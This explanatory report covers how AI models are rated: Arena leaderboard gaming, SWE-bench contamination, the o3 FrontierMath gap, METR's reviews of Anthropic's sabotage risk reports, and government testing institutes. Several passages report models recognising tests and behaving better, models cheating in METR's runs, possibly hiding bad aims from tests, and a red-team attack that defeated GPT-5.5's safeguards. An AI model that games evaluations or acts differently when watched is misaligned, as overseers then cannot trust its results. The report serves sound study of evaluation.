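Suppose model A beats model B in 75% of their votes, and B beats model C in two thirds of theirs. A is then three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so A is six times as strong as C. A should therefore beat C about 86% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena's software calculates the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91%.

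Each score has a margin of error, so Arena also publishes the best and worst rank that each model could plausibly hold.

Visitors keep bringing new questions, which is the great advantage over a fixed exam. The main drawback is that they can only reward what they notice, so a friendly, confident answer may beat a correct one.

### From research project to company

Berkeley researchers launched Chatbot Arena in 2023 and later renamed it LMArena, then Arena. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the project became a company in April 2025 and began selling detailed analysis of models' performance that September. By June 2026 it was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year from AI developers and other businesses. Arena said that month that it had more than 10 million monthly users, who had cast over 82 million votes.

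In October 2026 investors put another $200 million into Arena at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The University of California's investment arm had co-led the previous round in January, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). The university therefore has a financial stake in a rater that its researchers created.

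Some of the developers that Arena ranks are also its customers. They pay to learn how users respond to their models, which a developer trying to climb the ranking would also want to know. These payments give Arena a reason to keep those developers happy, though they don't show that paying customers get better scores.

The site has also become less open. LMSYS (2024), the research group then running it, said in its rules that the whole platform was open source and that anyone could run a copy. In its current rules, Arena promises to release only the ranking software and a fraction of the data.

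### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under made-up names and see the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some developers did this far more than others. Meta had 27 private variants on the main site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 in the first three months of the year, and the study found none from academic laboratories.

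Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models unusually rarely.

A developer can raise its score by testing many variants of a model and choosing the highest result, even if the variants are all equally good. Each score is the variant's true value plus some luck, so the highest score tends to be the luckiest.

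Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of a model, each with a true value of 1,300, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring 1,320 or more. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 46%, and the expected top score is almost exactly 1,320. The developer can publish the top score without disclosing the other 26.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain from publishing only the best score |
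|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |
| 100 | 25 points |

The first few variants raise the score most, and going from 27 variants to 100 adds only about five points. The gain is also proportional to the standard error, so collecting four times as many votes would halve the gain.

A standard error of 10 points is realistic. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and 1,000 votes give a standard error of about 11 points if opponents are evenly matched and there are no ties.

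A 20-point lead over a rival means winning only 53% of votes between the two, but it can move a model up several places because many models have very similar scores. When Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models landed between them.

Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was noise. That is correct, as two identical models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But a developer that can choose which score to publish can exploit this noise by publishing the highest one.

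Arena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. The study's simulations give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These results can't both describe the same situation. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and it estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The method behind the table gives about 14 points for that case, and ties would lower that slightly, so Arena's figure looks reasonable.

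Arena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best models. This is true when the variants really differ. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error had the same standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would score about 28 points above the average. About half of that lead would be real and half luck. But the real half would only mean that the model pleases Arena's voters more, which may be of little use to a hospital.

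#### Two ways to remove the luck

The rater could publish all 27 results. Readers would then see that the scores cluster around 1,300 and that the 1,320 was probably lucky. Singh and colleagues recommended this, and also recommended limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

The other remedy is to test the winner again and count only the new votes. The luck in the first test doesn't affect the new votes, so the expected score falls back to 1,300. If the rater combines old and new votes, the gain shrinks more slowly. A 20-point gain from 1,200 votes would still be 7.5 points after another 2,000 votes.

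Arena has adopted part of the second remedy. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has marked the score of any model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena doesn't say that it then drops the earlier votes, but it can do so, as it showed in July 2026 when it rescored Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards using only that month's votes.

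Arena has not adopted the first. Its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow a developer to test several private variants and withdraw one before its test ends. A developer can't stop the testing of an already public model this way. Arena says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may use it. But letting every developer run as many tests as Arena has room for will mostly help companies with many models to test.

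Publishing every result costs a rater almost nothing, but developers may take their unreleased models to other raters. Retesting costs more. A small rater that paid people $2 per vote would spend $2,400 to collect 1,200 new votes on one model.

### Learning what the voters ask

Arena's voters also supply developers with training material. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every question that Arena sends to the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with at most 3.3% for models from Reka, a smaller company.

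Arena said that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. It also accused the study of undercounting open models, which Arena put at 40.9% of the total. The study's own figures are close to that. It lists fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding them to the open-weight models gives 38.6%.

Old questions help developers raise a score because people repeat them. Of the questions Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

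To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. They tested the copies on 500 difficult questions that Arena had collected from its users, and OpenAI's GPT-4o picked between each answer and one from a rival model. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy trained with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy trained with 70% won 49.9%. Both copies trained on Arena data scored slightly lower than the first on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

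If human voters agreed with GPT-4o, the improvement from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale, or ten times the gain from picking the luckiest of 27 variants. Arena objects that no humans voted in this experiment, so it is weak evidence about the real ranking. Leading developers also have many conversations from their own users, so they would presumably gain much less from Arena's.

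One can fairly argue that this isn't cheating, because a model that gets better at answering common questions is more useful to the people who ask them. But the score could easily mislead a company that wants a model to review contracts.

A rater could limit the problem by giving all developers the same data or by removing repeated questions. Arena already removes some repeated questions, but it still shares conversations from private tests with the developers involved. A small rater that tests models through developers' servers can't stop those developers from seeing its questions.

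### Training on the answers

A developer may also have the answers to a fixed test. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real bug in public Python software. The model has to fix the bug, and a program then runs hidden checks on the repaired code. For about a year and a half, developers routinely reported their scores on it when they launched a model.

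OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

This could have happened without any developer intending it, because developers train models on public software, and the faults and their fixes had been on the internet for years.

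OpenAI also asked engineers to review 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. The engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). For example, one test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail.

If nobody could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, and by this stage a higher score could easily have come from memorization. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 percentage points, that its staff considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized a detail from the software's later release notes.

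OpenAI's criticism is credible partly because it had created the test itself. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed" as well.

#### What a hidden test costs

The usual defence is a hidden test set, like those of MLCommons and Gray Swan. The rater has to keep it from sponsors as well as the public, as Epoch AI's trouble with FrontierMath showed. Even then, the questions reach the developer's servers the first time the rater uses them. The rater can ask the developer to promise not to store them, or it can replace the questions after a few rounds.

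Writing good questions is expensive. To make SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. If each review took an hour and cost $100, the total would be about $510,000. At the same rate, the later audit of 138 problems, with at least six engineers on each, would add another $83,000. OpenAI can afford to spend half a million dollars on a test that was out of date within two years, but that would be a large part of many nonprofits' budgets.

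Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could see that the checks were unfair because they could read them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of private evaluation by raters that hide part of their process, and it counts Arena among them. A sensible compromise is to publish questions as soon as the rater retires them, so that outsiders can check past tests while the current one stays secret.

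### Testing one version and selling another

In April 2025 Meta publicized Llama 4 Maverick's result on Arena, where the model ranked second. But the version on Arena was not the one that people could download. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then tested the released version, which ranked about 32nd.

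Arena now requires developers who want a pre-release score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. It removes the model if this turns out to be untrue or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days.

A written promise only helps if somebody checks it. The best check is to buy access through an ordinary account, under a name the developer won't recognise, and run the test again. Consumer magazines buy their coffee makers from shops for the same reason.

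A rerun can easily catch a substitution that changes the score a lot. If a model scored 80% on 500 questions and the version on sale scores 70%, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. A fall from 80% to 77% could easily be chance, and the rater would need several thousand questions to be confident that it was real.

Developers can also change a model after release, so one check isn't enough. At Epoch AI's estimate of $1,000 to $10,000 per evaluation, checking 20 models every month would cost $240,000 to $2.4 million a year. A small rater could check a random fifth of them each month for $48,000 to $480,000 a year, as long as developers can't predict which models it will choose.

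### Choosing favourable settings

A developer can test exactly the model it sells and still report a score that reflects performance few customers will get, by testing at the highest effort setting. Many models have such a setting, which controls how long they work before answering, and the highest level can be slow and expensive. Arena's changelog lists Claude Opus 5 at both "high" and "max", so readers can at least see which setting each entry refers to.

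A developer can raise a model's score by letting it attempt each problem several times and counting any success. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the developer can report 83% by allowing five attempts, but a customer who tries once will still succeed only 30% of the time.

A score can also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files, run programs and correct its mistakes. Epoch AI significantly upgraded the scaffold it uses for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a model tested after that date may beat one tested before it only because it had better tools.

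Developers can also choose the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Arena's rules, published in April 2026 as *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed this for public models. A version that seems to be newer leaves out the line allowing it.

A rater can guard against this by fixing the settings in advance, applying them to every developer and publishing them beside the score. The right settings depend on what the test is for. A buyer wants to know how the model performs at the setting she will pay for, whereas someone testing whether it can help build a weapon should use the highest effort, the best tools and many attempts. Testing both ways roughly doubles the work, and the high-effort runs may cost several times as much as the others. A rater that can afford only one should say which it chose.

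### Good policies on paper

The Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute's panel rate companies largely on published documents, so a developer can raise its grade by writing better ones.

If an index rewards companies for having a procedure for stopping a dangerous launch, a developer could publish ten pages on who may stop a launch and how quickly they must decide, then never use the procedure. That developer would probably get a better grade than one with no such document but a chief scientist who has twice delayed a model. Cihon and colleagues warned about this gap between certificates and facts.

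Published policies still have some value because employees can quote them in an argument with their managers, and regulators or journalists can ask why a company broke them. But an index should give little credit for a policy until there is evidence that the company follows it, such as the number of launches delayed or complaints investigated.

Raters can test some policies from outside the company with little effort. If a company says it answers reports of dangerous faults within five days, a researcher who has found a real fault can report it and time the reply. One person could do this for ten companies in a few weeks. An internal whistleblowing line is harder to test because outsiders would have to interview employees, which takes time and usually needs the company's permission.

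### When the model recognises the test

AI models can now sometimes tell that they are being tested. While working on a SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". This was correct, although nobody had shown it the tests. GPT-5.2 was only trying to write a fix that would pass, but a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

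Suppose an agent deceives its user in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of a rater's tests as tests and always behaves well in those. The rater will then see deception in only 1% of runs and may certify an agent that is five times as deceptive as it looks. Running more of the same tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

A model can recognise the style of a test without having seen the questions before, so keeping the questions hidden doesn't help much. This weakens any certificate based on behaviour, even when the developer has done nothing dishonest.

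IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on Arena's latest funding, says that Arena made a similar point when announcing it. Arena's answer is its new Alignment Index, which uses sessions where people give agents real work. It counts how often an agent acts without permission, attributes something to the wrong source or falsely says that it has finished.

Watching real use is probably the best defence, because a model is less likely to detect a test. But it is only practical for a rater with many users, and it reveals little about rare disasters. Few users will ask an agent to do something that could bring down a power grid, and a rater shouldn't encourage them to. Models might also learn to recognise Arena's website.

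A small rater can make its tests more realistic by copying the files, mistakes and interruptions of an ordinary office, though this takes skilled people a long time. If it has access to the model's raw reasoning, it can also report how often the model wrote that it suspected a test. A model may suspect a test without writing it down, so finding no such statements would be only weak evidence that the model was fooled.

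## Do outside results agree with the companies' own reports?

Developers usually publish their own test results the day they release a model, and many readers never look for others. Outsiders can check those results by running their own tests or by judging whether the developers' evidence supports their conclusions.

A researcher at Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck calls these activities "fact generation" and "evidence analysis", and finds it odd that papers on AI auditing often lump them together. They take different skills. For example, a security tester can find out whether a developer's servers are secure, but that doesn't qualify her to judge a hundred-page argument that a model is safe.

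### What testing and reviewing can each catch

Testing can show that a developer's safeguards don't work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards and found a single method that got harmful answers across the malicious requests OpenAI had given them. Reading OpenAI's documents could have revealed this only if OpenAI already knew about it.

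But outside results cover only what was tested. In September 2026, METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten working days and used five tasks to study how much the model might speed up AI research. METR warned that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment (roughly, whether it has the aims its developer intended). The results appear in Anthropic's system card, where a hurried reader could take them for a general endorsement.

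METR drafted that summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The same terms applied to Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. METR (2026) judged that model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but it based this judgment partly on information Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview, so the result was not fully independent of the company's own account.

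Reviewers can catch bad reasoning about things that outsiders can't easily test, such as how well a company monitors its staff's use of a model. But they see only what the developer shows them, so they might never find out if it left out an embarrassing result.

Buck suspects that when AI systems become really dangerous, outsiders will produce only a small part of the relevant facts and developers will report the rest. If he is right, reviewers will matter more than testers, and it will become more important to decide how to treat a developer that shows reviewers very little.

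A reviewer who assumes the worst about what developers don't disclose gives them a reason to disclose more, but her grades may be wrong. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that graded developers. It initially gave Google a poor grade on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the project less credible. A reviewer who makes her best guess avoids this problem, but then a developer with something to hide benefits from keeping quiet. The reviewer could publish both grades with little extra work.

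### Why did o3 score 25% for OpenAI and 10% for Epoch AI?

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce. OpenAI reported a score of 25.2% for o3 in December 2024, but Epoch got only about 10% when it tested the public version of o3 the following April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Bad luck can't explain a gap of 15 points, since the sampling error on the difference is only about four. But several things had changed between the two tests:

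- **The model.** The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before release, wrote that the public o3 "is a different model", tuned for use in products. Every version on sale also used less computing power than the one the foundation had tested.
- **The computing budget.** Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said at the December announcement that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". This means that OpenAI spent a lot of computing power on each answer.
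- **The software around the model.** Epoch thought OpenAI might have used a better scaffold.
- **The questions.** OpenAI's score came from a version with 180 problems and Epoch's from one with 290.

Nobody has published how much each change contributed, but if the larger set kept all 180 original problems, the new questions can explain at most about ten points of the gap. OpenAI's score corresponds to about 45 correct answers out of 180. Even if the same o3 system had failed all 110 new problems, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. At least five points must therefore have come from the model, the budget or the software.

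OpenAI's own figures suggest that the computing power used per answer mattered most. OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. If OpenAI got that score from the same early model by using less computing power per answer, that difference alone could account for nearly the whole gap.

The 25.2% therefore looks like a real result. When o3 went on sale, OpenAI researcher Wenda Zhou warned that the product was more optimised for speed and everyday use than the December version, and might score differently. But the headline score exaggerated what customers would get, because OpenAI never sold the system that produced it. Announcing both scores together would have been fairer.

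Epoch gives much more detail about its own test conditions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* prints the full instructions each model receives and the limit of one million tokens per problem. A model that reaches 660,000 tokens must submit an answer in its next message. A developer that disputed Epoch's score could repeat the test under the same rules, but Epoch could not repeat OpenAI's test in this way.

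Two testers can also agree on a result that is wrong. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set. Many of those problems were presumably in the versions that OpenAI and Epoch had used to test o3. If Epoch had matched OpenAI's 25.2%, this would have shown only that both had run the same flawed test in the same way.

Even a correct score can give the wrong impression. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, did very well on FrontierMath but, as far as the post's author knew, could not solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

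### Three comparisons from 2026

These cases are less clear-cut than o3's because none involves a developer and an outsider both running the same public benchmark. They are still useful because the answer in each case depended on what someone chose to count.

#### GPT-5.4's time horizon

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can be expected to complete at a given level of reliability. Length here means how long the task would take a person. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. METR's staff then looked at the successful runs and found that the model had cheated in some of them. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

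Both figures come from METR. But a developer that relied on a program to count successes would have published the 13-hour figure in good faith and been wrong by a factor of two. To its credit, OpenAI describes this case, which involves its own model, in its advice to evaluators.

#### The pace of Anthropic's research

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares two estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving. Both use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the scores from many tests. The system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models put the rate of improvement at about 1.7 times the earlier rate, and METR's November assessment put it at 1.9 times.

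METR included newer models that Anthropic used only internally, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic understated anything. The gap is also small compared with the other uncertainties. Brinsa reports that METR's figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how difficult one assumes the tests are.

#### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. It wrote in a risk report that none of them thought it could.

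METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) called this wording somewhat overstated. Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card that three of the 16 first answered that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their answers, and afterwards counted all five as "no". It did not ask the eleven who had given the reassuring answer to clarify theirs.

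Two months later METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, fifteen people thought it unlikely, four of them only after Anthropic had contacted them, and nobody had recorded the other person's view. METR had relied on Anthropic's account, so its March review repeated the mistake of saying that all five had changed their answers. The error is small, but a reviewer can't avoid this kind of error without seeing the original records.

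The questionnaire was also too crude. Its most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it.

#### Telling exaggeration from different conditions

An outside test shows that a developer exaggerated a result only if it uses the same model version, questions, budget and scoring rules, and its result still differs by more than chance would explain. The o3 comparison doesn't meet this standard, because the two tests differed in at least the model version, the questions and the budget. Anthropic did overstate its survey evidence, since it and METR were describing the same 16 people and the same question.

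Whether a developer would prefer a high or low score depends on the test. OpenAI had every reason to want o3 to look good at mathematics, but a developer would rather report that its model is bad at designing weapons or replacing researchers. When a developer reports its own results on dangerous abilities, readers therefore have more reason to doubt a low score than a high one.

### What METR accepted and disputed in Anthropic's risk reports

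Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports, and the table shows its conclusions in four cases.

| METR's review | Accepted | Disputed | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The risk was very low | Whether the model would have to write down its bad intentions for them to affect its behaviour | Small cuts to Anthropic's report, which METR thought justified |
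| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The risk was very low but not negligible | Whether Anthropic's tests would catch hidden bad aims, and how capable the model was | Five passages in Anthropic's report; METR also reworded one minor point |
| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | The risk was very low | Whether Anthropic's evidence showed this | None in METR's review |
| November 2026: automated research by the models of mid-July | The risk was low | Whether the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |

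Sabotage here means harm a model does on its own initiative, such as hiding a flaw in code or corrupting its successor's training data.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict every time, and most of its objections concerned how Anthropic had reached it. In March, METR was unsure about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests, because the model might recognise that the scenarios were artificial. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, compared with five for the previous model, though it had used different equipment and checks for the two.

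Some of Anthropic's errors made its model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments on covert sabotage was flawed and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes.

METR's agreement with Anthropic in May depended heavily on hindsight. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it could. A certifier deciding whether to approve a launch would not have those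 months of public use as evidence.

The May review is also some evidence against Buck's view that the same organisation doesn't need to do both the testing and the reviewing, since METR used its own test results to reach its verdict. But METR could presumably have used good tests from somebody else.

METR's most useful objection in May was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could speed up research enormously while humans still chose its direction, and that might be dangerous too. By November METR thought something like this was happening at Anthropic, at about twice the earlier pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not carry out the investigation, went further than the official review. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that Anthropic's models seemed to her to have already crossed the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

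#### Drafts and redactions

A published review can make the developer's original work look better than it was. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine minor issues and three significant ones, but an earlier draft listed 17 minor and six significant ones. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems between the two versions. The fixes are good for safety, but they make it harder for readers to judge how reliable Anthropic's reports are before METR sees them. In March and May 2026, METR published two versions of each review, one of Anthropic's report as METR first received it and one of the revised text, and recommended the first. Other reviewers should also publish both versions.

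The redactions became much more serious over time. Anthropic removed five passages from its report in March, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR accepted all five redactions, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of the redactions had much influence on METR's conclusions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had a similar experience in October with their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

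METR's main November assessment was heavily redacted, as METR had seen far more than before and there was more to remove. But it was still reviewing records and interviews, and Brinsa notes that it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

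### Subjects that only one side covers

Most of these disputes concern what models can do and whether they might cause a catastrophe. On other subjects, there is often nothing to compare. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 evaluations published after release, looking for evidence on social effects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. The study also included interviews with developers.

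The study found that developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse, often superficial, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But they can't determine where the training data came from, what the model cost, or how a company treats the people who moderate its content. Developers could report all of this, but the interviews suggested that they give it low priority unless it helps sell the product or a regulator requires it.

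The comparison is a little unfair to developers. An academic can choose to write about bias and spend a year on the paper, whereas a release report has to cover everything about a model by launch. Many of the study's contributors also do outside evaluations. But neither point explains why developers' reporting would have declined.

Developers could at least make the tests they run easier to check. The 2025 Transparency Index scored companies on whether outsiders could reproduce their tests and whether anyone outside the company had assessed the model's risks. Only four points went to every company, and none was for testing, so at least one company failed each of these questions.

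### How far should a reader trust a self-report?

Developers have advantages as testers. They can use every version of the model, switch off its safeguards and read its full reasoning. They also have more money to spend on testing, which can change the result. OpenAI cites a test of hacking ability in which the AI Security Institute raised a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising when the institute stopped.

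Developers also know how to get the best performance from their models. GPT-5.5 does better at long hacking tasks when the software around it condenses earlier work so that the model keeps track of what matters. An outsider whose software lacked this feature would get a lower score and might conclude the model was safer than it is. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on such settings, and asks those testing capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own programming tool. This should make outside scores more accurate, but it means outsiders depend on the developer to tell them how to test its models.

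A developer's report that its model can do something alarming is generally credible, even if an outsider fails to get the same result. The developer probably tried harder, and it had little reason to invent bad news. A report that the model lacks such an ability deserves more doubt, because the developer may have stopped looking too soon.

Selective reporting is the main reason not to rely on self-reports alone. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor on ten tests and does worse on ten others, and the developer publishes only the first ten. An outsider who reruns those ten will confirm every number, but readers will still wrongly believe the new model is generally better. A rater can prevent this by choosing the tests itself and running the same ones on every model, or a developer can prevent it by announcing its list of tests before it knows the results.

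| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests | What the model can do with a large budget and the best tools | That the developer also published its unwelcome results |
| An outside test before release | Some of the model's abilities and faults, in time to delay the launch | That the developer will sell the same version; anything the tester had no time to examine |
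| An outside test of the product | What customers get at stated settings; that a particular safeguard fails | The most the model could do; what happened during training |
| An outside review of the developer's evidence | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence supplied | That the developer supplied all the evidence and recorded it correctly |
| Months of public use | That ordinary use has not yet exposed a serious problem | Whether the launch was safe to approve; how the model behaves inside the company |

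## How do university and nonprofit raters compare with government institutes?

The government institutes that test AI models in London and Washington rely on developers' goodwill for access, much as the nonprofits do. Of the three government bodies that matter most here, only the EU's has a general legal power to demand access to a model. Many people nonetheless see governments as the obvious certifiers because they don't depend on donors or on developers' contracts.

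### The institutes and their powers

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament establishes it. In 2025 it advertised a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while METR lists 25. Its first published results, in 2024, used code names for four models from major companies. It now names some models. For example, it has published hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download.

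The US institute is part of NIST, the standards agency, and has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). Most of the institute's reports on named models came out while it was CAISI.

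It is also much smaller than its British counterpart. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for it.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the institute's mission includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The institute must also guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. A foreign buyer might reasonably hesitate to accept its certificate for an American model because of those last two duties.

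The US AI Safety Institute's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests and did not cover other leading developers.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger formal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't settle whether the model complies with the Act, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can request access to the model through an API or other means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

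The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A university laboratory or a nonprofit could therefore gain access that no developer has to give it today. The Act's enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is hardly any record of how the AI Office will use them.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its provisions on model testing concern only what models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence. They gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things.

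The agencies had to build a classified benchmark and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify. The agencies must consult NIST, but it does not lead the work.

They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to select. The developer can also decline and share the model anyway. The order says that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

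The Congressional Research Service notes that important developers may decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that the order provides no new money. It also mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Because of this, developers may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary test.

In August a White House official announced that the government's voluntary AI safety tests were final but did not immediately say what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The testing framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

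Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Experience with public benchmarks suggests that there will be mistakes. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the FrontierMath problems, and there is no obvious reason why a secret test written in 60 days would contain fewer errors.

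### Where each kind of body has the advantage

Access is no longer the government institutes' clearest advantage. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested leading US models with the safeguards switched off, which an academic with an ordinary account can't do. But the nonprofit METR now has a team working inside Anthropic, and neither institute is known to have anything similar. Most university raters still have far less access than METR or the institutes.

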